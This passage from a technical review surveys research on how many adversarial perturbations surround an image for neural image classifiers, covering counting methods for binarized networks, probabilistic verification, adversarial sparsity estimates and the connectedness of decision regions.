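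Larger patterns, known as regular Hadamard matrices, work the same way and give k directions, each with 1/√k of FGSM's predicted rise. With 100 directions, each perturbation agrees with FGSM on 55% of the values and produces a tenth of the rise. Splitting the image into 100 groups would give a hundredth. In any set of k orthogonal sign patterns, at least one is no more closely aligned with the FGSM direction than the Hadamard patterns are.

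The experiment used 500 correctly classified ImageNet images and budgets of 4, 10 and 16 levels, and stopped at 100 directions per image. On an undefended Inception v3, it found over 50 directions for 30% of the images.

For an Inception v3 trained on one-step adversarial examples, the search at budgets of 10 levels or more found no directions for about 80% of images, but at least 90 for most of the others. The failures are a symptom of gradient masking, in which the gradient at the clean image is misleading and every perturbation aligned with it can fail. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before computing the gradient, a one-step attack with a budget of 16 levels raised the same network's error rate from 22.0% to 64.8%. The attack therefore fooled the network on more than half of the images it had classified correctly, although the direction search had found adversarial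 directions for only about 20%.

Ensemble adversarial training, the defence that gives the paper its name, adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. Only a small share of images could then be attacked in many directions, but iterative white-box attacks still fooled these networks about as often as they fooled the network with two peaks.

Tramèr and colleagues also corrected their earlier term, "subspace", and proposed "cone" instead, with a dimension that varies with the budget. The successful perturbations can't form a subspace because every subspace includes the zero perturbation, which leaves the image unchanged.

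### Attacks confined to random subspaces

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues let the attacker change only a random subset of pixel values, with a new subset drawn for each image. They ran PGD for 16 steps against undefended networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attack success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values, or about 15,000 for an ImageNet image.

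They found that the number of values and the budget trade off in a simple way. For an Lp budget, the success rate depends almost entirely on one quantity,

ε · (v/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The quantity is ε · v/n for L∞, where q is 1, and ε · √(v/n) for L2, where q is 2. An attacker who can change only a quarter of an image's values therefore needs four times the L∞ budget (8 levels instead of 2, for example) or twice the L2 budget.

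A linear classifier shows where the rule comes from. With an L∞ budget, an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the values they may change, so a random quarter of the values gives on average a quarter of the full shift. With an L2 budget, the shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a random quarter gives about half. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had already derived the L2 scaling for the smallest successful perturbation in 2016, according to Godfrey and colleagues.

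Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against the combined quantity, and the curves for different numbers of values nearly coincided on all three datasets, under both L∞ and L2. On MNIST, the L2 rule also held for randomly oriented subspaces, where the attacker can move only along certain mixtures of all the pixel values.

The rule fits less well for L1 budgets. There 1/q is 0, so the number of available values shouldn't matter, but success fell when the attacker had very few. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success also dipped at the largest L1 budgets, so PGD may be part of the reason for the mismatch.

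The L2 rule also gives an estimate of the number of orthogonal directions, because perturbations that change separate groups of pixel values are always orthogonal. If an image's smallest successful perturbation has length D, the rule suggests that an attacker who can change only one of k equal groups needs a perturbation of length about D√k. A budget of ε then allows about (ε/D)² groups, the same number as the lemma gives. This estimate is rough for a single image, because the rule describes averages over many images.

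Random subspaces work because they capture a predictable share of the gradient, but a well-chosen subspace can capture far more. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) computes a subspace from the network's weights, without following input gradients. Removing each perturbation's component in this subspace cut attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing its component in a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. The attack therefore depended mostly on the chosen subspace, though about a third of its success remained without it.

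### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines dimension differently, by how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If data points fill an m-dimensional space evenly, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points inside it by 2ᵐ. If doubling the radius increases the number of neighbours from 10 to 80, the dimension is therefore 3.

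In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate the dimension from the distances r₁ to rₖ between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

dimension ≈ −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ)).

The estimated dimension is higher when a point's neighbours lie at similar distances from it, as they tend to in spaces of many dimensions. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. In one illustration, an adversarial example had an estimate of 4.36 and a normal one 1.53, although both had the same number of neighbours at the same average distance.

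Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary images lie close to a surface of fairly low dimension, and that a perturbation which can alter every pixel pushes an image off it. The neighbours of an adversarial example should then come from several such surfaces and span more dimensions. They estimated this number of dimensions in each layer of a network, using as few as 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 images, and trained a detector on these estimates. The detector outperformed several earlier ones against five attacks.

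Their estimate measures how the normal data are arranged around an adversarial example, because the neighbours it uses are ordinary images. It doesn't count directions of attack, so a high score doesn't show how many other perturbations would have fooled the network.

The measure also depends heavily on how the attacker made the example. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) trained each detector on examples from the same attack, and with the same confidence κ, as those it was tested on. On CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 89% of Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0 but only 40% at κ = 40, and 43% of elastic-net examples at κ = 0. A single detector trained on a mixture of confidence levels did worse, catching less than 45% of the examples from any attack.

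Adversarial examples made on a different network were also hard to detect. On MNIST, elastic-net examples with κ = 40 fooled the target network about 98% of the time, and the detector caught only 31% of them. Lu and colleagues add that Athalye and colleagues had already evaded the same detector with high-confidence examples.

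## On networks small enough to count, how many adversarial inputs surround an image?

Counting adversarial images, rather than directions, requires a finite set of candidates, such as images in which each pixel is either black or white. An image of n such pixels has n neighbours that differ in one pixel and n(n − 1)/2 that differ in two. The budget is the number of pixels the attacker may flip, which is an L0 budget.

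### Trying every one-pixel change

When only one flip is allowed, a computer can test every candidate. Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) did this in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, using images of a straight line as a simplified picture of a surgical instrument. The images ranged from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels, and 75 small convolutional networks had to tell whether the line's angle lay between 0° and 40°. Each network trained on every image that the drawing procedure could produce at a given size and angle step, and classified all of them correctly.

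Kügler and colleagues then flipped every pixel of every image, one at a time, because searching by optimisation had not worked on binary images. The largest set had 10,998 images of 6,400 pixels each, which gave about 70 million candidates per network. All 75 networks misclassified some of their candidates. Any two images in a set differ in at least two pixels, so none of these errors come from a flip that turned one valid image into another.

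The adversarial examples all came from lines close to 0° or 40°, where the correct class changes. Most of the successful pixel flips were some distance from the line, so they didn't make its angle ambiguous. The share of flips that succeeded fell as the images got larger, though the paper gives the shares only in graphs. Testing every pair of flips would take far longer, since an 80-by-80 image has about 20 million pairs.

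### Why counting is harder than searching

A search can stop at the first solution it finds, but a count must include every solution. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, illustrate the difference with the formula "(p or not q) and (q or not p)", which is true when p and q are both true or both false, so the count is 2.

Counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp-P complete"). #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where any proposed solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P itself. Computer scientists widely believe that these problems are much harder than finding one solution.

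Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that counting the inputs that satisfy a given property is #P-hard, even for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They showed how to turn any logical formula into such a network and a property that holds for exactly as many inputs as the formula has solutions.

Random sampling can estimate the share of adversarial inputs when they are common. If 20% of the candidates are adversarial, a sample of 1,000 gives the share to within a few percentage points. If only one in a billion is, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be zero.

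### Turning a network into a formula

In a binarized neural network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every hidden unit outputs one of two values, so each unit is equivalent to a simple logical statement. In one example from Baluta and colleagues, a unit adds up three inputs, each +1 or −1, and switches on if the sum is at least −0.87. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the unit switches on exactly when at least two of the inputs are +1.

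Statements of the form "at least k of these n inputs are on" describe the whole network. To count adversarial inputs, Baluta and colleagues add the conditions that the input differs from the clean image in at most a given number of pixels and that the network assigns it a different class.

The paper's example network has three input bits. It outputs 1 for 011, 101 and 111, and 0 for the other five inputs. If the clean input is 111, flipping one bit changes the output only for 110, so there is 1 adversarial input. Allowing two flips adds 001, 010 and 100, which all change the output, so the count rises to 4 of the 6 inputs that differ from 111 by one or two bits.

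Translating the statements into a form solvers accept adds helper variables, which can distort the count. If one helper can be true or false without affecting anything else, the formula has two solutions for each adversarial input. Baluta and colleagues avoid this by counting only distinct settings of the input pixels, and prove that their translation preserves that number.

The counter then estimates the number of solutions without listing them all. It adds random conditions, such as "an even number of these pixels are white", each of which keeps about half of the remaining solutions. Once few enough are left, a solver lists them. If 40 solutions meet ten such conditions, the estimate is 40 × 2¹⁰, or 40,960. With the settings used in the experiments, each estimate should have at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. For an estimate of 900, that means a true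 count between 500 and 1,620.

### Counts for 10-by-10 digits

Baluta and colleagues shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels and made every pixel black or white. They trained four binarized networks and drew 30 test images at random. They used four budgets for each image and network, which gave 480 counting problems, each with a time limit of 24 hours. The table gives the average number of adversarial inputs per image, with their share of all candidates in brackets.

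| Hidden units per layer | Clean accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 561 (11.1%) | 26,631 (16.5%) | 685,415 (17.5%) | 16,765,457 (22.3%) |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 789 (15.6%) | 35,156 (21.7%) | 928,964 (23.7%) | 21,011,934 (27.9%) |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 518 (10.3%) | 24,015 (14.9%) | 638,530 (16.3%) | 18,096,758 (24.0%) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 664 (13.1%) | 25,917 (16.0%) | 830,129 (21.2%) | 29,138,314 (38.7%) |

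There are 161,700 ways to choose three pixels out of 100, and 26,631 is 16.47% of that, which matches the published share. The candidates in that column are therefore images with exactly three flips, although the paper describes its condition as "up to" a given number. Including images with fewer flips among the candidates would lower the share only to 16.0%.

The counts grow from left to right mostly because there are more candidates. For the first network, the count at five flips is about 30,000 times the count at up to two, but there are also about 15,000 times as many candidates, so the share of candidates that are adversarial only doubles.

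The counter ran out of time on 26 of the 480 problems. Seventeen of these were for the largest network at five flips, so its average of 29 million comes from only 13 images. That average may be too high or too low if the unfinished images differ from the others. The third network has fewer adversarial inputs than the first at every budget up to four flips, although Baluta and colleagues conclude that the first has the fewest. Their averages differ by only 7% to 11%, too little to rank the two networks when a single estimate can be off by a factor of 1.8.

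### Did adversarial training reduce the counts?

Baluta and colleagues also retrained each network on FGSM examples with up to two flipped pixels. One method generated all the examples before retraining, and the other generated new ones during it. They counted adversarial inputs after one and five epochs, again allowing up to two flips. Four networks, two methods and two stages gave 16 comparisons with the original networks, and the retrained network had more adversarial inputs in 11 of them.

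Baluta and colleagues say this supports an earlier claim that ordinary binarized networks are more robust than adversarially trained ones. The evidence is weak, because only one of the 16 pairs differs by more than a factor of 1.8 (518 before retraining and 961 after), and both numbers in each pair are estimates. The training also used a one-step attack, which often leaves networks vulnerable to stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues counted directions instead of images and found that adversarial training greatly reduced the number of directions.

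### Exact counts and misclassified images

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the estimates with exact counts by using binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one pixel at a time and merges branches when the remaining tests are the same. To check whether at least 50 of 100 pixels are white, the diagram only has to track the number of white pixels so far, so roughly 2,500 nodes cover all 2¹⁰⁰ images. Building the diagram for a whole network is slow, but counting with it afterwards is quick.

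Zhang and colleagues checked the estimation tool against exact counts on 115 problems that both methods could solve. The estimate was within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count in 89 cases, or 77%, and chance could easily explain the shortfall from the guaranteed 80%. Some errors were still large. On a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the average estimate for up to two flips was 875, less than half the average exact count of 1,806.

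These counts include images that the network got wrong before anyone changed a pixel. By definition, the neighbours of such images aren't adversarial examples. The table shows how many of the ten test images, one for each digit, were already misclassified.

| Input pixels | Hidden units per layer | Images already misclassified | Average share counted as adversarial, up to 2 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
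| 100 | 100 | 4 of 10 | 35.8% |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 6 of 10 | 44.8% |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 3 of 10 | 27.8% |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 1 of 10 | 9.3% |

In every row, the average share is smaller than the proportion of images that the network already misclassified. If a network also gets most neighbours of a misclassified image wrong, these images could account for nearly the whole average.

The prevalence of adversarial examples varied widely among the correctly classified images. The first network in the table classified six of the ten images correctly. Within three flips, two of those six had no adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made up at most 3% of the candidates for another two, and more than 3% for the remaining two. On the 784-pixel network, eight of the nine correctly classified images had no adversarial example within six flips, while the ninth had one within a single flip.

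Baluta and colleagues may have included misclassified images too. They don't describe removing them, and the guide to their software, *NPAQ* (2019), says the tool picks a random MNIST image. At accuracies of 76% to 88%, a network would get about four to seven of 30 random images wrong. If all the neighbours of seven such images counted as adversarial, they alone would raise the average share to 23%. The first network's average for up to two flips was 11%, so either its sample contained fewer misclassified images or the tool didn't count all their neighbours. The published averages don't show which.

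### How far exact counting can go

Exact counting takes much longer as the number of flips grows. For the network with one hidden layer of 100 units, Zhang and colleagues needed on average 0.65 seconds per image for up to two flips, 23 seconds for three, 11 minutes for four and almost five hours for five. With six flips, the program ran out of memory on all ten images on a machine with 128 GB. Wide layers hinder exact counting more than large images do. The 784-pixel network has layers of only 30 to 50 units, and the program took four minutes per image for six flips.

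Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) improved the estimation method instead. The usual translation can produce a formula with millions of variables for a network of a few hundred units. Their solver keeps each unit as a single "at least k of n" statement and produces a proof of its reasoning that a separate program can check. The new method gave fully checked counts for 86% of a set of robustness problems, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and was 218 times faster. The proofs also exposed a bug in the solver during development. Yang and colleagues describe the networks that earlier solvers of this kind could handle as "toy-sized", with hundreds of units and a few layers.

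Downing, Eiers and colleagues count the neighbours of an input that a quantized network misclassifies. Quantized networks round every value to a fixed number of digits, and their units can take more than two values.

### Counting for ordinary networks

Most networks have real-valued weights and inputs. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, because the allowed region then contains infinitely many points, the useful measure is the share of the region where the network makes errors. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call this share the violation rate and show that computing it is #P-complete when the inputs come from a finite grid, such as the numbers a computer can store.

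Their exact method uses a verifier, a program that can prove whether a region contains an input with a given property. It asks two questions about each region:

1. Does the region contain any input that the network gets wrong?
2. Does it contain any input that the network gets right?

If the region contains no violations, its violation rate is 0%. If every point in it is a violation, the rate is 100%. If it contains both violations and non-violations, the method cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. In an example with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, it found 8,951 violations, or 87.7% of the points. The same procedure would work for an image if the starting region were the set of allowed perturbations and a violation were a wrong class.

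Marzari and colleagues also developed a faster method that estimates the rate. It samples some violations and cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats until the region is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it multiplies that count by 2ˢ. Each violation has a 2⁻ˢ chance of being in the final region, so the result is correct on average even if the cuts are uneven.

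The lower bound is the lowest figure from t runs, after dividing each run's result by 2^β, where β is a small positive number. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that can't be negative exceeds its average by a given factor, so one run gives a figure above the true rate with a probability below 2^(−β). The lowest figure is too high only if every run was too high. With β = 0.02 and 350 runs, that probability is below 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Applying the same method to the inputs that the network gets right gives an upper bound.

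The table compares running times. The last row is for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Exact count | Estimated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 layers of 32 units | 196 to 234 minutes | 34 to 45 minutes |
| 5 | 2 layers of 32 units | unfinished after 24 hours | 121 to 124 minutes |
| 10 | 2 layers of 32 units | unfinished after 24 hours | 300 minutes |
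| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 6 layers of 50 units | unfinished after 24 hours | 240 to 246 minutes |

The upper and lower bounds were 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points apart. For example, one ACAS Xu network broke a safety rule on between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in the region tested. A standard verifier would have returned a single violation without showing what share of inputs caused one.

Later methods give guaranteed bounds that tighten as they run. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) brought the bounds for three ACAS Xu networks to within 0.7 percentage points of each other in an hour. A newer exact counter took at least four hours on the same networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) sorts parts of the input region into proven safe, proven unsafe and undecided. If 90% is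 proven safe and 6% proven unsafe, the safe share is between 90% and 94%. The method keeps dividing the undecided part until that gap is small enough.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) aims to locate the unsafe inputs as well as count them. An exact answer would take too much computation, so the paper uses an approximation with a high-confidence guarantee.

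### What applies to full-size classifiers

Counting is hard for networks of any size, so it is unlikely that any method can count exactly and quickly in every case. Averages for large classifiers could also mislead in the same way as those for small ones, because they may combine images that have no adversarial examples with images that have millions. They also need to exclude images that the classifier got wrong from the start.

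The measured shares are a poor guide to larger networks. If 11% of an image's candidates are adversarial, 20 random tries have about a 90% chance of finding at least one, but Szegedy and colleagues found that random sampling around ordinary images hardly ever succeeds. The kind of change also differs, since flipping five pixels turns 5% of a 10-by-10 digit from black to white or the reverse, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a slight change to every value. Binarizing a large network and counting the copy's errors doesn't solve the problem, because Marzari and colleagues point out that the copy and the original generally make errors on different inputs.

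The biggest obstacle for the exact method, which repeatedly cuts the region in half, is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and cutting the range of each one in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² regions. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) therefore treats statistical estimates of the share as the practical alternative to an exact count. For networks as large as ImageNet classifiers, Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, sample points at the edge of the allowed region and report how many errors they find. That number grows with the time spent sampling, so it doesn't estimate how many adversarial examples exist.

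## How many adversarial inputs surround an image for full-size networks?

Researchers cannot count adversarial examples exactly for full-size classifiers, so they measure related quantities. They confine an attack to smaller and smaller parts of the allowed region, look for one perturbation that changes the predicted class of many images, or estimate how often random noise fools the network. Estimating the number of adversarial examples from any of these measurements requires an assumption about where the examples lie.

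### Adversarial sparsity

In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) let the attacker search only a random part of the allowed region and measure how large that part must be to contain an adversarial example. They call this average size the image's adversarial sparsity, which is high when successful perturbations are rare.

Under an L∞ budget, the allowed region is a cube. Olivier and Raj consider only its corners, where every pixel value has moved by the full ε, because strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use the whole budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵. To measure the sparsity of one image, they take these steps:

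1. Pick a random corner and put the 3,072 pixel values in a random order.
2. Free the first m values for the attacker to change, and hold the others at the chosen corner.
3. Run PGD, resetting the held values after every step.
4. Lower m if PGD succeeds and raise it if PGD fails, until a binary search has found the smallest m that works.
5. Repeat from 100 random corners and average the results.

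For a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, this takes a few seconds per image on one graphics card. The L2 version replaces the corner with a random direction and measures how many radians the attacker must be able to turn away from it. Sparsity is undefined for an image with no adversarial example, so Olivier and Raj average only over images on which the attack can fool the classifier.

### Results on CIFAR-10

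The table gives L∞ results at a budget of about 8/255. The last network is much larger than the others and underwent a newer form of adversarial training.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Sparsity (pixel values) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 0% | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, trained on one-step attacks | 40.1% | 229 |
| ResNet-18, trained on PGD | 47.2% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained | 65.8% | 202 |

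On the undefended network, the attacker needed to control fewer than 2% of the pixel values, with random noise on the rest. PGD training raised this share to 9%. The network with the highest robust accuracy had lower sparsity than the two smaller defended networks. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first protects the images that had few adversarial perturbations, so the images that remain vulnerable are those with many.

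Sparsity also varies greatly from image to image. Across 100 images on the undefended network, the standard deviation was 52.8, nearly as large as the average.

Olivier and Raj also measured preprocessing defences that strong attacks had already broken completely. JPEG compression raised the L∞ sparsity from 56.8 for the undefended network to 80.9, and smoothing each pixel with its neighbours raised it to 77.7. Rounding pixel values to fewer levels raised it only to 60.1, but rounding and smoothing together raised it to 86.6. None of these defences raised the L2 sparsity. Olivier and Raj conclude that some broken defences still remove part of the adversarial set under L∞.

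That conclusion depends on how well the confined attack works. JPEG compression and rounding have no useful gradient, so Olivier and Raj had to use approximate ones. With a poor approximation, PGD could still succeed in the full cube but fail more often in a small part of it, which would raise sparsity without removing any adversarial examples. The increases are also small compared with the effect of ordinary data augmentation. Training on images patched together from pieces of several others raised sparsity to 105, although the network still had no robust accuracy.

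### From sparsity to a count

Suppose an image has k adversarial corners, scattered evenly over the cube. Freeing m values gives the attacker 2ᵐ corners to choose from, and about one corner in 2ⁿ/k is adversarial, where n is the number of values in the image. The attack should therefore start to succeed when m reaches about n − log₂ k. Olivier and Raj prove that, under this assumption, the expected sparsity lies within these limits:

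(n − log₂ k) / 4 ≤ sparsity ≤ n − log₂ k + 1.58.

They publish no counts for their networks. The counts below come from putting their measured averages into these limits and into the exact formula they derive the limits from.

| Network | Sparsity | Adversarial corners, from the limits | Adversarial corners, from the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 56.8 | 2²⁸⁴⁵ to 2³⁰¹⁷ | 2³⁰¹⁵ |
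| ResNet-18, trained on PGD | 277 | 2¹⁹⁶⁴ to 2²⁷⁹⁷ | 2²⁷⁹⁵ |

On this reading, about one corner in 10¹⁷ is adversarial for the undefended network and one in 10⁸³ for the trained one. These figures describe a typical vulnerable image, because averaging the sparsity averages the exponent. The average number of adversarial corners per image would be much higher, because a few images with very low sparsity would dominate it.

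Assuming even scatter gives close to the lowest count that the measurements allow. We can fix an order for the pixel values and group the corners into blocks whose corners differ only in the first 57 values. There are 2³⁰¹⁵ blocks, and each random starting corner belongs to one of them. If the attack succeeds from half of the starting corners, at least half of the blocks contain an adversarial corner, so there are at least 2³⁰¹⁴ adversarial corners. The same argument gives at least 2²⁷⁹⁴ for the trained network. The argument requires the median sparsity to be close to the average and PGD to finish at corners, but the adversarial corners can be arranged in any way.

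Failed attacks also make the count too low. If PGD misses an adversarial corner among those it is allowed to search, the binary search returns a larger m than necessary.

The true number can be much higher than an estimate that assumes adversarial corners are scattered evenly. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 100 pixels, the attacker must free 39 pixels on average. Assuming even scattering, that gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ adversarial corners, but the true number is 5 × 10²⁵, nearly 30 million times as many. The adversarial corners all lie on the same side of a flat boundary, so most blocks that contain one contain a great many.

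### What random noise finds

If only one corner in 10¹⁷ were adversarial, random noise would almost never fool the network. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) tested random noise on CIFAR-10 in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, drawing 100 perturbations per test image uniformly from the whole cube at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under noise | Images with at most 1% of noise samples misclassified | Accuracy under PGD |
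|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

For the standard network, the gap between 94.38% and 79.17% means that at least 15% of the test images were classified correctly when clean but wrongly in more than 1% of the noise trials. Under even scatter, an image would need a sparsity of about 6 or less for noise to fool the network that often. Some images may well have a sparsity that low, since the average is 57 and the standard deviation is 53. The noise results therefore don't rule out even scatter, but they show that the adversarial share differs by many orders of magnitude between images.

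A flat boundary is the opposite case. If every pixel value had an equal effect on the classifier's score, a sparsity of 57 would mean that about one corner in six was adversarial, and that about 5% of noise samples from inside the cube would succeed. That is too high for most images, since on at least 79% of them noise succeeded no more than 1% of the time. The share for a typical image on an undefended network probably lies between the two cases, or between about 2³⁰¹⁵ and 2³⁰⁶⁹ corners. (The comparison is loose, because the sparsity and noise figures come from different networks.)

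Adversarial training reduces the number of adversarial corners by a factor of about 10⁶⁶ if they are evenly scattered and about 600,000 if the boundary is flat. Both factors apply only to images that remain vulnerable.

Some evidence suggests that the decision boundary is close to flat near an image. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest error. For example, an error rate of 1% at a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 away in L2. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared this prediction with the distances measured for neural networks and found that most test images came close to it. Adversarial examples scattered evenly around an image would not produce that relationship.

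### One perturbation for many images

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) estimated the number of regions around an image instead of the number of corners. Fort looked for a single perturbation that makes a network assign many images to different classes, all chosen in advance. The attack adds the same perturbation P to n images and adjusts P with the Adam optimiser to lower the average cross-entropy loss for their n target classes.

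The main experiments tested attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The images came from CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and each had a random target class. After 200 steps, a single perturbation made the network classify every image as its own target class in batches of up to about 160 images. In larger batches, the total number of images classified as their targets was higher, but some images were not. Images of pure random noise were about as easy to attack as photographs.

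Fort then used a simple model to estimate how many regions surround each image. Suppose there are N regions within reach, each belonging to one of C classes, and that a perturbation which takes one image into a region takes every other image into a region of some random class. The chance that all n images land in their target classes is 1/Cⁿ, so finding a perturbation that works for all of them requires about

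N ≥ Cⁿ.

With 160 images and 1,000 classes, this gives 10⁴⁸⁰ regions around each image. Fort states the result more loosely, as 10 to a power in the hundreds.

Being able to change the labels of many images with one perturbation doesn't, in general, imply that there are many regions around each image. Take two images and two classes, and suppose that brightening the first pixel changes only the label of image A, while brightening the second changes only the label of image B. An attacker can produce all four combinations of labels, although each image has only two regions around it. With 160 images that each respond to a different pixel, one perturbation could produce any of 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, and the formula would give 2¹⁶⁰ regions around each image instead of two. A multi-attack therefore shows that a network responds differently to the same change in different images, but not how finely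 the space around any one of them is divided.

Fort also tried this with noisy copies of one image instead of different images. With little noise, no single perturbation could send 64 copies to 64 random classes, because the copies moved together. They became as easy to redirect as 64 separate images only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3, and by then the network gave almost no probability to the image's original class. Nearby points therefore tend to stay in the same region.

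The perturbations were also larger than the usual budgets allow. Their L∞ size fell as resolution rose, but Fort describes it as "still pretty large compared to the standard 8/255" at higher resolutions. So even if the simple model were right, 10⁴⁸⁰ would not be the number of regions within a standard budget.

Other experiments in the paper show more directly how varied the predicted classes around an image are. Fort found a perturbation that put an image in five different chosen classes when added one to five times. Fort also found two perturbations that define a flat slice through the space of images, on which the predicted classes form a picture of a tortoise and spell out a word.

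### Are the regions separate?

There is evidence that the number of regions is not enormous, if a region means a connected piece of one class. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested whether a path can join two images that a network puts in the same class without leaving that class. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line crosses another class, the algorithm moves the midpoint to the nearest point it can find in the images' class, then repeats the process on each half.

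An algorithm looked for paths between pairs of images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, puts in the same class, using only images that CaffeNet also puts in that class. It was tested on 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. One image in each pair was an ordinary photograph. The other was a second photograph that the network put in the same class, an adversarial example made from a photograph of something else, or a random image perturbed until the network gave it the same label. The algorithm found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight. A photograph of another object that has been altered until the network calls it a puma is therefore connected to real photographs of pumas through images that the network also calls pumas.

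This suggests that each class forms one large connected region, so a network with 1,000 classes would have about 1,000 regions. But the regions aren't convex. A random mixture of two images from one class stayed in that class about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually left it.

The result is compatible with Fort's tortoise, because a flat slice through a connected object can show several separate patches, just as a cut across the fingers of a hand gives four separate discs. The result also does not show how the adversarial set of one image is arranged, because Fawzi and colleagues let their paths go anywhere. Two adversarial examples within 8/255 of an image may be connected only by a path that goes beyond that distance.

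Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, then looked for holes in the decision region of a class. They joined four images of one class into a closed loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. No such surface exists if the loop runs around a hole. They tested 1,000 loops on each of six ImageNet classifiers and found a surface for all 6,000. As a check, they ran the same procedure on an artificial region with a known hole, and it correctly found no surface for the loop around the hole.

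The procedure checked only sampled points on each surface, about half a grey level apart, and it missed artificial holes smaller than that. Some points may also have had pixel values that no image file can store. The networks were still vulnerable to small perturbations, although the procedure found no sign that their classes were broken into separate pieces. This is possible because the boundary of a large connected region can pass very close to an image.

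### Estimating the adversarial share directly

Researchers can also avoid assumptions about scatter by estimating the share of the whole cube that the network gets wrong. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that plain random sampling needs about 10 million samples to measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10%.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts multi-level splitting, a method that breaks a rare event into a series of common ones. The method starts with, say, 10,000 random points in the cube and computes the logit margin at each. It keeps the tenth with the highest margins, sets a cut-off at the lowest margin among them, and copies them until there are 10,000 points again. Each copy then takes many small random steps, and the method rejects any step that leaves the cube or takes the margin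 below the cut-off. This spreads the copies over the part of the cube where the margin is above the cut-off, and the next round raises the cut-off again.

The process ends when the cut-off reaches zero, where misclassification begins. If twelve rounds each keep a tenth of the points and 30% of the final points are misclassified, the estimated share of misclassified inputs is 0.1¹² × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻¹³. The misclassified points are also a varied collection of adversarial examples. The method uses only the network's outputs, so making the gradients zero is not enough to defeat it.

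Webb and colleagues first checked splitting on a small network that predicts collisions between cars. Other researchers had already established which of 500 safety properties the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172 of these properties and none of the others, while plain sampling with 10 billion points missed eight. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two methods gave similar estimates wherever the share of adversarial inputs was large enough for both to work. The CIFAR-100 network had about two million parameters, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

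Webb and colleagues plot these shares for individual images and give no average, so we can't tell from their results how many adversarial corners the ResNet-18 networks have. The method could come close to answering this. Estimating a share of one in 10¹⁷ takes about 17 rounds, and one in 10⁸³ takes about 83. Starting the points at corners would make the estimate directly comparable.

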